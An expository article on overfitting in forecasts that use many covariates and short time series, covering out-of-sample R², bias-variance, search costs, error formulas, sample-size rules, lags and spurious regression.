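# Overfitting in forecasts that use many covariates and short time series

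## What overfitting means in a forecast built on covariates

A statistical model overfits when it fits noise, the accidents in past data that will not recur. It then matches the past better than it forecasts the future. The risk is high when the series is short and many covariates might explain it, which is common with yearly and quarterly data.

Suppose a planner must forecast a country's electricity consumption for next year. The planner has 40 yearly consumption figures and 20 other series that might help, such as population, industrial output, winter temperature and the price of gas. Consumption is the target. Each of the other series is a covariate, meaning a variable other than the target's own past that is used to help forecast it. Because next year's covariate values are unknown, the planner uses each covariate's value from the year before. The number of observations, n, is 40, and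 the number of covariates in the model, p, is 20.

The standard tool is linear regression, which builds the forecast as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{20}x_{20}$$

The x's are the values of the covariates. The weights b₁ to b₂₀ are the coefficients. Each is how much the forecast changes when its covariate rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The constant b₀ sets the general level. The planner finds these 21 numbers by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between fitted and actual consumption over the 40 years.

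Some of the past movement in consumption is signal, meaning that it followed the covariates in a way that will hold next year too. The rest is noise, such as the effect of a strike, a recording error, or a mild spring that happened to coincide with high gas prices. Least squares fits the coefficients to the total without separating signal from noise. With 21 coefficients to estimate from only 40 years of data, the sizes of some coefficients will be the result of coincidence, and the planner will use them in next year's forecast.

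### Measuring forecast error

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one miss of 10 units counts as much as a hundred misses of 1 unit. The error is in-sample if the planner computes it on the data used to build the model, and out-of-sample if the planner computes it on data held back from the model.

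A mean squared error depends on the units of the target, so forecasters often convert it into a ratio. The familiar in-sample R² is one minus the model's mean squared error divided by the variance of the target around its own average. For a least-squares fit it runs from 0 to 1, and people read it as the share of variance that the model explains. The out-of-sample version looks similar and answers a different question. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, defined it as

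$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y}_t)^2}$$

where ŷₜ is the forecast for period t from a regression fitted on data up to period t−1, and ȳₜ is the historical average over the same past. Neither forecast uses anything that a person standing at t−1 could not have known. A value of 0.10 means that the model's mean squared error is 10% below that of the historical average, and a value of −0.30 means that it is 30% above. There is no lower limit. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, accordingly treat the statistic as a contest between two models, one that uses the covariates and one that ignores them.

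Negative out-of-sample R² values are common in published work. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares machine-learning methods with the Phillips curve (the textbook link between inflation and economic slack), and every model had a negative value at the shortest horizon. The worst scored −0.93 on the data available at the time, so its mean squared error was nearly twice that of a forecast of no change. One method, gradient boosting, reached 0.51 and 0.63 at the two longer horizons.

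Papers use different denominators to compute out-of-sample R², so their figures may not be comparable. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), a study of investment forecasts, divides by the variation around the average of the test period. Nobody knows that average in advance, and no constant forecast can beat it, so a model can improve on the historical average and still get a negative score. Below, out-of-sample R² means the gain over a benchmark that was available when the forecast was made.

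The benchmark is a simple forecast without covariates, and a few such forecasts recur throughout the literature. The historical average forecasts the mean of all past values. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, so it forecasts last December's sales for next December. Exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink by a constant proportion with each step back in time. ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving average) combine the target's recent values with the model's recent errors, if necessary after converting the series into changes from one period to the next. The strongest benchmark depends on the series. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, points out that the historical average ignores seasonality and is therefore too low in the high season and too high in the low season.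 The planner's yearly figures have no seasonality, and the "no change" forecast, also known as the naive forecast or random walk, is the natural benchmark if consumption drifts.

### Noise, bias and variance

Why should a model with more information forecast worse than an average? The standard answer starts by writing next year's outcome as Y = f(x) + ε. Here f(x) is the best forecast anyone could make from the covariate values x, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The planner does not know f and has only an estimate of it, f̂, from the 40 past years. The expected squared error of the forecast then splits into three parts:

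$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(f(x)-E[\hat f(x)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x)\big]$$

The University of Michigan's *Bias-variance decomposition derivation* (2024) sets out the algebra in two steps. The first writes the forecast error as ε plus the gap f − f̂, then squares and averages it. The cross term is zero because next year's noise has mean zero and is independent of the data used to fit f̂, which leaves σ² plus the average squared gap. The second step adds and subtracts the average forecast E[f̂] inside the gap, then squares and averages again. The cross term is again zero because the deviations of f̂ from its own mean average to zero.

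If the 40 years could run again many times, with the same underlying relationships and fresh noise each time, every rerun would give the planner slightly different coefficients, and therefore a different forecast from the same covariate values. The squared bias measures how far the average of these forecasts lies from the truth, and the variance measures how widely they scatter around that average. The term σ², or irreducible error, is the noise in next year's outcome, which no model can remove. The planner sees only one run and cannot tell whether its noise happened to produce a good forecast.

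Adding covariates reduces bias but increases variance. The historical average has almost no variance, because 40 years are enough to estimate an average fairly well, but it ignores any signal in the covariates. A regression on all 20 can capture their linear signal, but it requires 20 more estimates, each with some random error. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015) stress in *Modeling Basics* that bias and variance rarely change by equal amounts, and that a little more bias can greatly reduce variance. By a formula in Tipton's *Designing for Prediction* (2026), which assumes independent observations, 20 covariates must truly account for about 54% of the target's variance before a least-squares fit to 40 observations can match the plain average in expectation. If they account for only 40%, the planner would still do better to use the average than a regression on all 20.

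Including a covariate with no signal adds estimation error without reducing bias. Its true coefficient is zero, which a model that omits it gets exactly right and a model that includes it has to estimate with error. Clark and West (2006) point out in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* that if the extra covariates are useless, the larger model should have the larger forecast error, so a tie is already mild evidence in their favour. A covariate can therefore have a weak but real relationship to the target and still not improve the forecast when included.

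None of this shows up in the in-sample fit. When the planner adds a twenty-first covariate, least squares can give it a coefficient of zero and reproduce the old fit, so the squared error cannot rise. In practice it nearly always falls, because almost any series of 40 numbers lines up a little with the leftover errors. Twenty columns of random numbers would give an in-sample R² of about 0.51 on average (20 divided by 39), and 39 covariates would normally give a perfect fit. Choosing the model with the smallest in-sample squared error therefore amounts to choosing the one with the most variables, as the textbook section *Selecting predictors* warns. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) lists the rule against choosing a time-series model by its in-sample fit among 32 principles for evaluating forecasts, and notes that forecasters often violate such principles, even in academic studies.

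### Estimation and search

So far the planner has used all 20 covariates. Many forecasters would instead keep only the three that fit best, which leaves four numbers to estimate instead of 21. This reduces the variance from estimating coefficients, but noise now also affects which covariates are chosen. There are 1,140 ways to pick three covariates out of 20, and the set that fits best does so partly because of chance correlations with past consumption.

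Statisticians put both effects on one scale with the degrees of freedom of a fit, a measure of how strongly the fitted values follow the observed ones, noise included:

$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

Forecasting every year by the average uses 1 degree of freedom, and reproducing all n data points uses n. A regression on covariates fixed in advance uses as many as it has coefficients, so 21 for the planner's full model, which is why degrees of freedom are also called the effective number of parameters. Counting coefficients gives too low a number when the covariates are chosen using the same data. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023) explain in *Degrees of Freedom* that a subset of k covariates named before looking at the data uses k degrees of freedom, while the best subset of k found by searching uses more, and they call the excess the search cost. It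 arises because a small change in one year's figure can alter which covariates are selected, making the whole fit jump toward the data.

Searching for covariates can add more degrees of freedom than there are coefficients in the chosen model. In *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, Tibshirani (2014) simulated 20 observations with 10 candidate covariates and used best-subset search to choose among them. When the search kept slightly fewer than three covariates on average, the fit used about nine degrees of freedom. Tibshirani also worked out a case with 100 observations and 100 mutually uncorrelated covariates, none of them related to the outcome. At the setting where searching adds the most degrees of freedom, the procedure keeps about 32 covariates, and the search adds nearly 50 degrees of freedom on top of those 32.

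A reader can get some idea of the estimation noise in a published equation by counting its coefficients, but can't see how many covariates the planner tried before choosing those. Three covariates taken from an engineering model of demand look the same in the finished equation as three found by trying 20. The search also need not be automated, since a planner who plots a dozen series and keeps the promising ones is searching too. The same is true of a planner who borrows a covariate because earlier researchers tried many and reported that it worked.

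### Why time series make both worse

The formulas above come mostly from settings in which observations are independent and researchers can add one by surveying another person, whereas the planner gains only one observation a year. *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, suggests how few parameters a short series can support. Hyndman took the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations from the M-competition, an early forecasting contest, and fitted models without covariates, using an automatic procedure that weighs fit against the number of parameters. The procedure chose models with no estimated coefficients for 32 of the series and with one for 95. Only two series got models with as many as three.

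Forty years of data also contain less information than 40 independent observations, because consumption, population and output change little from one year to the next. Two slow-moving series will often rise and fall together for a decade by chance. By a standard approximation, if two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.8 with their own previous value, the chance correlation between them over 40 years varies about as much as it would with nine independent observations. Coefficients are therefore less certain than the number of years suggests, and a search through 20 such series turns up stronger chance correlations than it would if the observations were independent. Campbell and Thompson review this problem for stock returns, where many of the proposed covariates are highly persistent and researchers have tried large numbers of them. They also show that a short sample can give a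 single coefficient the wrong sign. In the early 1930s American share prices were very low relative to earnings, which in theory points to high future returns, but the regression fitted to the data up to then forecast that shares would do worse than safe assets.

The relationship itself can also change. The decomposition assumes that next year's outcome comes from the same f as the outcomes of the past 40 years, and if it does not, the change enters the forecast as bias. A relationship that was real but has ended is no more useful to a forecaster than a coincidence. Campbell and Thompson note that American interest rates began to behave very differently after a 1951 agreement between the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, and that forecasts of stock returns from interest rates would look better if the sample started later.

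Dropping the old years can help, but it leaves fewer observations for estimating the coefficients. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) treats the length of the record as something to optimise. The variance of next period's shock doesn't depend on that length, so the forecaster chooses it to reduce estimation error. A longer record makes the estimates less variable but is more likely to include outdated relationships. With many covariates, the forecaster has little scope to shorten the record. If the planner drops the first 20 years to escape an outdated relationship, only 20 observations remain for 21 coefficients, and least squares no longer has a unique solution.

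## How much error each added covariate brings

Each coefficient that the planner estimates lowers the error on past data and raises the expected error of the forecast. For least squares, exact formulas give both amounts, using only n, p and the noise variance σ². They hold under fairly strict assumptions:

- The observations are independent of one another.
- The target is a linear function of the covariates plus noise, and the noise has the same variance whatever the covariate values.
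- The covariates follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and next year's values come from the same distribution.
- The planner chose the covariates before looking at the target.
- p is smaller than n − 1.

To keep the algebra short, suppose also that the planner knows each series' average and works with deviations from it, so the model needs no constant b₀.

### The two error formulas

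The noise in 40 years of data is a list of 40 numbers, or one point in a space of 40 dimensions. With p covariates, least squares can match any pattern that lies in p of those dimensions, so it also matches whatever part of the noise lies there. Independent noise has the same variance in every direction. The fit therefore removes pσ² of the total nσ² on average, and division by n gives the in-sample error:

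$$E[\text{in-sample error}] = \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

*A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) proves the same result with matrix algebra. It holds for covariates of any distribution.

Out of sample, the expected squared error is again σ² plus squared bias plus variance. The bias is zero here, because the target really is a linear function of the covariates, so only the variance from errors in the coefficients remains to be found. Let X be the table of past covariate values, with one row per year, and let Σ be the matrix of variances and covariances of the covariates. The coefficient errors have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, and their expected contribution to the squared forecast error is

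$$\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\left\{\Sigma\,E\big[(X^\top X)^{-1}\big]\right\}$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For Gaussian covariates the expected inverse is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1). Σ and Σ⁻¹ then cancel to give the identity matrix, whose p diagonal entries are all 1. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives this proof in three lines. Adding the new noise gives

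$$E[\text{out-of-sample error}] = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) point out in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that correlation between the covariates does not change the added error, because Σ cancels. If the planner includes two gas price series that nearly duplicate each other, their coefficients will be erratic, but the errors in the coefficients offset each other in the forecast as long as the two prices keep moving together.

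With n = 40, the formulas give the following values in units of σ². The last column is the extra out-of-sample error from adding one more covariate with no signal.

| Covariates (p) | In-sample error | Out-of-sample error | Cost of one more useless covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 4.33 | 0.54 |

Each added covariate lowers the in-sample error by the same amount but raises the out-of-sample error by more than the one before. A useless covariate raises the out-of-sample error almost 20 times as much in a model that already has 30 covariates as in one that has two. With 39 covariates the expected out-of-sample error is infinite, and with more than 40, least squares has no unique solution.

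Textbooks often give a simpler approximation for the out-of-sample error, σ²(1 + p/n), which *A rigorous introduction to linear models* derives for large samples. Under this approximation, the error rises above σ² on new data by as much as it falls below σ² on old data. For 20 covariates and 40 observations it gives 1.5σ², below the exact 2.05σ². Rosset and Tibshirani's decomposition explains the gap. If next year's covariate values repeated those of a past year picked at random, the coefficient errors would add 0.5σ² on average. New covariate values add a further 0.55σ², because least squares fitted the coefficients to the old values.

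The planner does not know σ², but can divide one formula by the other to get a multiplier that turns an in-sample error into an estimate of the forecast error. The multiplier is n(n − 1)/[(n − p)(n − p − 1)], or 4.1 for 20 covariates and 40 observations. Rosset and Tibshirani trace this correction to work by the statistician John Tukey in 1967. When p is half of n, the variance of the estimate is roughly 16 times what it would be if the planner knew σ². The estimate is also too low if the planner found the covariates by searching.

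### Uneven covariates cost more

Real covariates often have spikes. A gas price may be stable for 35 years and then triple in one, and that year alone can largely determine the coefficient. Statisticians call an observation's pull on its own fitted value its leverage. Tipton shows that uneven leverage increases the error from estimating coefficients, and calculated the increase for several patterns of covariates with 100 observations and 10 covariates. Skewed covariates made this error about a third larger than it would be with perfectly even leverage. Covariates that were both skewed and correlated made it about 80% larger, so correlation can add to the error when the covariates are not Gaussian.

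Rosset and Tibshirani found a similar pattern in simulations with 100 observations and 50 covariates. The formula was accurate for Gaussian and evenly spread covariates, but gave values that were too low for covariates with frequent extreme values.

An indicator that equals 1 in a single exceptional year, such as the year of a long strike, is the extreme case. Least squares fits that year perfectly, but the fit gives no information about the next strike. The indicator can still keep the strike from distorting the other coefficients, but it uses up one observation.

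The table probably also understates the planner's error, because 40 years of slow-moving series contain less information than the 40 independent observations the formula assumes.

### When a covariate repays its cost

Suppose the planner is considering a single covariate. Without it, the forecast is the known average, and the mean squared error is the whole variance of the target, which is σ² plus the part due to the covariate. With it, the mean squared error is σ²(1 + 1/(n − 2)). The covariate therefore improves the forecast only if its part of the variance exceeds σ²/(n − 2). Expressed as a share of the target's total variance, the threshold is

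$$\rho^2 > \frac{1}{n-1}$$

or 1/39, about 2.6%, with 40 observations. If both forecasts also have to estimate the average, the threshold becomes 1/38, which is still 2.6%.

The same threshold can be expressed as a t-value, which is a coefficient divided by its standard error, the typical error in estimating it. A covariate breaks even when its true coefficient is about 1.03 times its standard error, so it is worth including if its true effect is larger than the typical error in estimating that effect. The usual test of statistical significance requires an estimated t-value of about 2, so a covariate can fail the test and still be worth including. But the planner can't apply the threshold of 1 directly, because the true t-value is unknown. The estimated t-value varies from sample to sample by about 1 in either direction, and a useless covariate gets an estimate above 1 or below −1 about a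 third of the time.

Suppose winter temperature affects electricity consumption and accounts for 1.5% of its variance. With 40 years of data, including temperature raises the expected squared error by about 1%, because its effect cannot be estimated precisely enough. With 68 years, including it would begin to reduce the error. A good forecasting model may therefore omit a covariate that has a real effect, and the best set of covariates can grow as the record gets longer. *Optimal selection of sample-size dependent common subsets of covariates for multi-task regression* (2020) accounts for this by treating the number of observations available for estimating the coefficients as separate from the number used to choose the covariates.

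The added error comes from estimating the coefficient, so a planner who can get the effect of temperature from an engineering study may include temperature with little added error. Shrinkage, which pulls estimated coefficients toward zero, can also reduce the added error.

For p covariates, the threshold is p/(n − 1), or 51% for the planner's 20. Tipton's formula gave 54% because it also counts the error from estimating the constant and compares the model with an average that includes the observation being forecast. If 20 uncorrelated covariates each account for 2% of the variance, or 40% in total, the regression's expected squared error is still 23% larger than the average's. If three covariates chosen in advance accounted for the same 40%, the expected squared error of a regression on those three would be 35% smaller than the average's.

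The more covariates a model already has, the more of the remaining variance a new one must explain to be worth adding. With n observations and p covariates already in the model, the next covariate must explain at least 1/(n − p − 1) of the variance that the others leave unexplained. With 40 observations, that is 2.7% after two covariates, 5.3% after 20 and 11% after 30.

### Rules of thumb

Many modellers use a fixed ratio of observations (n) to covariates (p). The best known comes from the biostatistician Frank Harrell, whose textbook *Regression Modeling Strategies*, as quoted in freerangestats.info's *Simulations to explore excessive lagged X variables in time series modelling* (2017), advises keeping p below n/10 or n/20. If the modeller selects variables, p includes all the candidates, not just those kept.

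The rule comes from medicine. Harrell, Lee and colleagues (1985) warned of overfitting when a study has, for each potential predictor, fewer than about 10 patients who died or reached another endpoint. For the planner's 40 years, the rule allows four covariates, or two in its strict version.

The formulas support much of the rule, including its assumption that the error added by estimation depends mainly on the ratio of p to n. Four covariates add 11% to the noise variance and two add 5%, so the rule keeps the added error modest. Counting candidate covariates also makes sense, because searching through them also fits noise.

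But the n/10 rule limits the error that covariates add without accounting for the error they remove. According to the break-even formula, a regression beats the average when p is below ρ²(n − 1), where ρ² is the share of variance that the covariates truly explain. With 40 observations, that allows at most three covariates if they explain 10% of the variance, 11 if they explain 30%, and 27 if they explain 70%. Nearly all of the gain is gone at these limits, so they are not targets. A limit of n/10 is therefore about right for beating the average when the covariates explain 10% of the variance. It is too loose when they explain less and can be far too strict when they explain more.

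Harrell makes the same allowance in *Multivariable Modeling Strategies*, a chapter of the textbook, where the limit of n/15 applies when the true R² is low. In tightly controlled experiments, where the signal is strong, a small sample can support many parameters. In a discussion-group post, *logistic model with quite a small sample size*, Harrell (2015) adds that a better rule would not be strictly proportional to the number of parameters. For yes-or-no outcomes, Harrell suggests having at least 96 + 15p cases of the rarer outcome, so even a model without covariates needs 96.

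*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, by Riley, Snell, Harrell and colleagues, replaces the fixed ratio with a calculation. The modeller enters the number of candidate parameters and the R² that earlier studies suggest, and the formulas give a sample size. One of the four criteria is that overfitting should exaggerate the estimated effects by no more than about 10%. Meeting this criterion with 30 parameters and an expected R² of 0.7 takes 206 observations, or about 7 per parameter. The number per parameter rises to 23 for an R² of 0.3 and 79 for an R² of 0.1. In the paper's worked example, a model of lung function with 25 parameters, meeting all four criteria takes 918 people, or about 37 per parameter.

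The 10% criterion is a much higher standard than beating the average. Under it, the planner's 40 years of data would support seven parameters if the expected R² were 0.7, and three if it were 0.3. A forecaster who only wants a smaller error than the benchmark's can accept more overfitting than the criterion allows, but a doctor who acts on each patient's predicted value may not be able to.

Time-series textbooks have their own rules, usually a minimum series length for each type of model. In the Hyndsight post, Hyndman dismisses these rules, including the common advice to have at least 30 observations for an ARIMA model, because they ignore how noisy the series is and often how many parameters the model has.

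### Lags and seasonal terms

A lag is an earlier value of a series, such as the gas price two years ago. A model with several lags of the same covariate needs a coefficient for each, so each lag adds as much to p as a new covariate does. Lags can also shorten the usable record, because the first years have no earlier values.

If the planner uses five covariates with one lag each, the expected out-of-sample error is 1.15σ². With four lags each, there are 20 coefficients. If the covariate records don't go back any further, the longer lags also remove three years from the sample, which leaves 37 observations and raises the expected error to 2.25σ². The extra lags would have to carry a lot of signal to offset that increase.

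freerangestats.info illustrates this with simulated data. The post generates three unrelated series, takes 110 observations of one as the target, and uses the other two as covariates. Harrell's rule allows 11 candidates at most, and the post suggests five or six, because neighbouring observations in a time series overlap in what they tell the modeller. An automatic ARIMA search already considers up to ten parameters. With the two covariates added, the budget is gone.

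The post then adds 20 lags of all three series, which makes 62 candidate terms. Converting the series into changes removes one observation and the lags remove 20 more, leaving 89. By the formula, the expected error of such a model is about 3.4σ². The least-squares model with all 62 terms forecast a steep decline, based on covariates unrelated to the target. An ARIMA model without covariates gave a forecast more consistent with how the series was generated. The post presents this single simulated case as an illustration.

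Seasonality also adds coefficients to the model. Hyndman notes that a seasonal pattern usually takes m − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of periods in a year, so monthly data need 11. With three years of monthly sales, the model estimates the level for January from three Januaries. The error in that estimate adds a third of σ² to the forecast error, even without covariates. A covariate must then explain about 4.3% of the remaining variance to offset the error it adds, compared with 2.9% without seasonal terms.

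Hyndman recommends Fourier terms, pairs of sine and cosine waves that together trace a smooth yearly curve, when the seasonal period is long relative to the sample. Two pairs and a constant need five coefficients instead of 12, and add 0.14σ² to the error instead of 0.33σ². Two pairs work well if sales rise and fall gradually over the year, but they cannot reproduce a sharp peak in December alone.

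## Drawing up the list of candidate covariates

The planner can shorten the list of 20 candidates before fitting anything. Dropping the gas price because nobody can know next year's price does not add to overfitting, since the decision doesn't depend on noise in past consumption. Dropping it because it correlated weakly with past consumption does add to overfitting, and under Harrell's rule it still counts as a candidate. It is therefore better to make as many of these decisions as possible from knowledge of the covariates alone.

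### A reason written down in advance

For each candidate, the planner can write down why it should change before consumption does, whether it should raise or lower consumption, and how long the effect takes. Industrial output is easy to justify, because a factory that expands this year will draw more power next year. If the fitted coefficient on output later turns out negative, the planner can easily see that it contradicts the written reason.

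*Bagging in Tourism Demand Modeling and Forecasting* (Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun, 2017) describes systems that forecast arrivals from incomes in the visitors' home country, prices at the destination and its competitors, and exchange rates. The forecaster removes variables until the rest are statistically significant and have the signs that economic theory predicts. But theory seldom specifies how long a variable takes to have an effect, as Granger and Newbold (1974) complained in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*. The tourism systems therefore include four quarterly lags of each variable, which typically turns a handful of well-founded covariates into more than 20 terms. If the reason for including a covariate also specifies its lag, the forecaster can leave out most of those terms.

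### What the planner will know, and when

Forecasters know the future values of some covariates, such as holidays and planned promotions, but not of most. Even past values can arrive late. If the statistics office publishes last year's industrial output in April, a planner who forecasts in January has to use the figure for the year before that.

Offices also revise their figures, sometimes years later. Forecasters call each published version of a data set a vintage. Testing a model on today's vintage gives it information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. *Forecasting in the Fog* measures this effect for inflation models with a Revision Sensitivity Index, which is the root mean squared error on the data available at the time minus the error on revised data. A positive index means that some of the model's apparent accuracy comes from hindsight. Most studies of inflation forecasting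 use revised data. If the planner cannot obtain old vintages, covariates that offices rarely revise, such as temperatures and market prices, are safer candidates.

A more serious form of hindsight is to use the covariate's actual value for the period being forecast. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) covers forecasts of electricity demand on the small networks that supply streets and neighbourhoods. The vast majority of the papers it reviewed used actual weather, and it found only three that used weather forecasts. Errors measured with actual weather show how well a model estimates demand when the weather is known, but not how well it would have forecast demand.

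### When the covariate must itself be forecast

Suppose consumption, measured as a deviation from its average, equals βx + ε, where x is next winter's temperature, also as a deviation from average, and the planner knows β. With the true temperature, the forecast would miss by ε. With a temperature forecast that misses by e, it misses by ε + βe. If e averages zero and is independent of ε, the expected squared error is

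$$\sigma^2 + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

Without temperature in the model, the expected squared error is σ² + β²Var(x). Including temperature therefore helps only if the planner can forecast it more accurately than its historical average does. The temperature forecast achieves a fraction 1 − Var(e)/Var(x) of the reduction in expected squared error that a perfect one would give. This fraction is the out-of-sample R² of the temperature forecast.

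If winter temperatures have a standard deviation of 2°C and each degree of cold adds 1% to consumption, temperature contributes 4 squared percentage points to the variance of consumption. Including a temperature forecast with a typical error of 1.5°C reduces temperature's contribution to the forecast error variance from 4 to 2.25. If the typical error is 2°C, including the forecast gives no improvement. If the planner uses last winter's temperature instead and winters are unrelated from year to year, the contribution is 8, twice what it would be with no temperature in the model. Error in estimating β adds to these figures.

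Forecasting a covariate from its own past reduces its predictive value by a predictable amount. If the gas price has a correlation of 0.8 with last year's price, the best linear forecast from last year's price keeps 0.8², or 64%, of the covariate's predictive value. With a correlation of 0.3, it keeps 9%. Either forecast is a fixed multiple of last year's price, so the planner can put last year's price directly into the regression instead. Athanasopoulos and colleagues chose to use only lagged economic variables in their regressions, so that nobody has to forecast incomes or exchange rates first. They did this after an earlier tourism forecasting competition in which the usual economic models did worse than models without covariates.

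The same limit applies to large pretrained models. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) tests a two-pass procedure in which a model forecasts the covariates, then forecasts the target again with its median covariate forecasts treated as known future values. The second pass adds no observations, so it can help only by making better use of the data the model already had.

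Covariate forecasts from outside can add information that the planner's 40 yearly figures don't contain. A weather service, for example, has satellites and physical models. Its forecasts may still need correcting, however. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) describes the winning entry in a contest to forecast hourly electricity demand 16 to 40 hours ahead. The errors in the supplied weather forecasts were correlated over time, and the team corrected those forecasts before using them to predict demand.

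A planner who has an archive of old covariate forecasts should fit the coefficient to those rather than to actual values. If the forecasts equal the truth plus independent noise with half the covariate's standard deviation, least squares gives a coefficient 20% smaller, and the covariate keeps 80% of its value, compared with 75% when the coefficient is fitted to actual values. *SLiDE* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model built for covariates, adds this amount of noise to the future inputs in one experiment and retrains every model on them. The new model kept the best average rank. On one task, two rivals that had beaten it with exact inputs fell behind, so a comparison made with exact covariates may pick the wrong model for practical use.

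### What the target's own past already contains

Consumption changes slowly, so last year's figure is a good forecast. If consumption has a correlation of 0.8 with its previous value, that value alone accounts for 64% of the variance, leaving only 36% for the covariates to explain. A covariate that follows the same slow movement can correlate strongly with consumption without improving the forecast. Granger and Newbold therefore argued that a covariate has to explain the part of the target that the target's own past does not.

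*Combining Forecasts From Nested Models* (Clark and McCracken, 2006) starts from the common finding that linear models using only the target's past often forecast better than models with added information. Even a covariate that there seems to be strong reason to include, such as temperature in demand forecasts for small electricity networks, may not help. In *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018), adding temperature hardly changed the accuracy and made three of the methods worse. Actual temperatures helped no more than forecast ones, so errors in the weather forecast don't explain the result. The *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* also cites contrary evidence, including a case in which temperature accounted for about half the variation in demand at a transformer. Whether temperature helps seems to depend on the network, so the planner has to test it on the series at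 hand.

### Unrelated series that move together

That check is harder than it looks, because slow-moving series often correlate by chance. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule asked why "nonsense-correlations" arise between time series. One of his examples, reproduced in *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014), compares a series on marriages with the death rate in England from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, and their correlation was 0.95.

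Granger and Newbold showed that regression can easily make unrelated series look related. They simulated pairs of independent random walks, series that change by a new random amount each period, with 50 observations each. Regressing one on the other gave a significant coefficient about three-quarters of the time, when it should have done so 5% of the time. A valid test would have needed a t-value of about 11 instead of 2. With five unrelated random walks as covariates, the regression appeared significant in 96% of the simulations, and the average R², adjusted for the number of covariates, was 0.59.

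They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and other spending for 1947 to 1962, only 16 years of data. The corrected R² was 0.99 for the levels of the series and −0.03 for their yearly changes. A common warning sign is that the fitted model's errors stay positive for several years and then negative for several more. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which measures this, is near 2 for errors without such runs and near 0 for errors with very long ones.

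Unrelated series can appear related even when they are stationary, meaning that they keep returning to a stable average. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, simulated pairs of independent first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise. Such series are stationary if the fraction is below 1. With 100 observations and the same fraction for both series, a standard test found a relationship 13% of the time for a fraction of 0.5, 29% for 0.75 and 52% for 0.9. Longer series did not lower these rates, because the threshold for significance shrinks as fast as chance correlations do.

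The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. Take two independent series, scaled to mean zero and variance one, with correlations a and b with their own previous values. Multiply them together year by year, and the average of the products is approximately their correlation. Products one year apart have a correlation of ab, products two years apart (ab)², and so on. Adding these up gives the variance of the chance correlation r in a long sample, which Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024) prove in *ARMAr-LASSO*:

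$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}$$

Independent observations would give 1/n. The two series therefore contain as much information about their correlation as a smaller number of independent observations, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

The following values are for 40 years of data. The last column shows how large a correlation, positive or negative, two unrelated series exceed 5% of the time.

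| a | b | Effective sample size | 5% threshold for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 40 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 | above 0.9 |

If the planner applies the usual threshold of 0.31 to 20 unrelated candidates as persistent as those in the third row, about seven will pass. As both correlations approach 1, the series amount to a single observation, as *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) puts it, so the planner cannot estimate the correlation between them.

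The formula assumes stationary series whose dependence fades by a constant proportion each year. The planner also has to estimate a and b. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) reports simulations in which the estimates averaged below the true values. By a standard approximation, a true value of 0.8 gives an average estimate of about 0.72 with 40 observations. The planner would then calculate an effective sample size of about 13 instead of 9 and set the threshold too low.

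### Removing the persistence

The simplest remedy is differencing, or modelling the changes from one year to the next instead of the levels. In Granger and Newbold's simulations with five random walks, differencing cut the rate of false findings from 96% to 6%. It also works for stationary series. If each of two series has a correlation of 0.8 with its own previous value, their yearly changes have an effective sample size of about 37, compared with 9 for the levels.

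Differencing can also remove signal. If consumption follows population over decades, the yearly changes may show little of that relationship because short-run noise dominates them. Granger and Newbold recommended differencing highly persistent series but did not consider it a universal solution. They suggested building models in levels and in changes and comparing them.

Granger and colleagues prefer to include lags of the target, and if necessary of the covariates, because they attribute spurious regression to models that leave out the target's own dynamics. Adding one lag of consumption requires one coefficient, whereas adding an extra lag of each covariate would require 20. In one of the procedures that Athanasopoulos and colleagues use, the forecaster fixes the number of target lags before testing the economic variables, so that no covariate is selected for predictive information that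 the target's past could have supplied.

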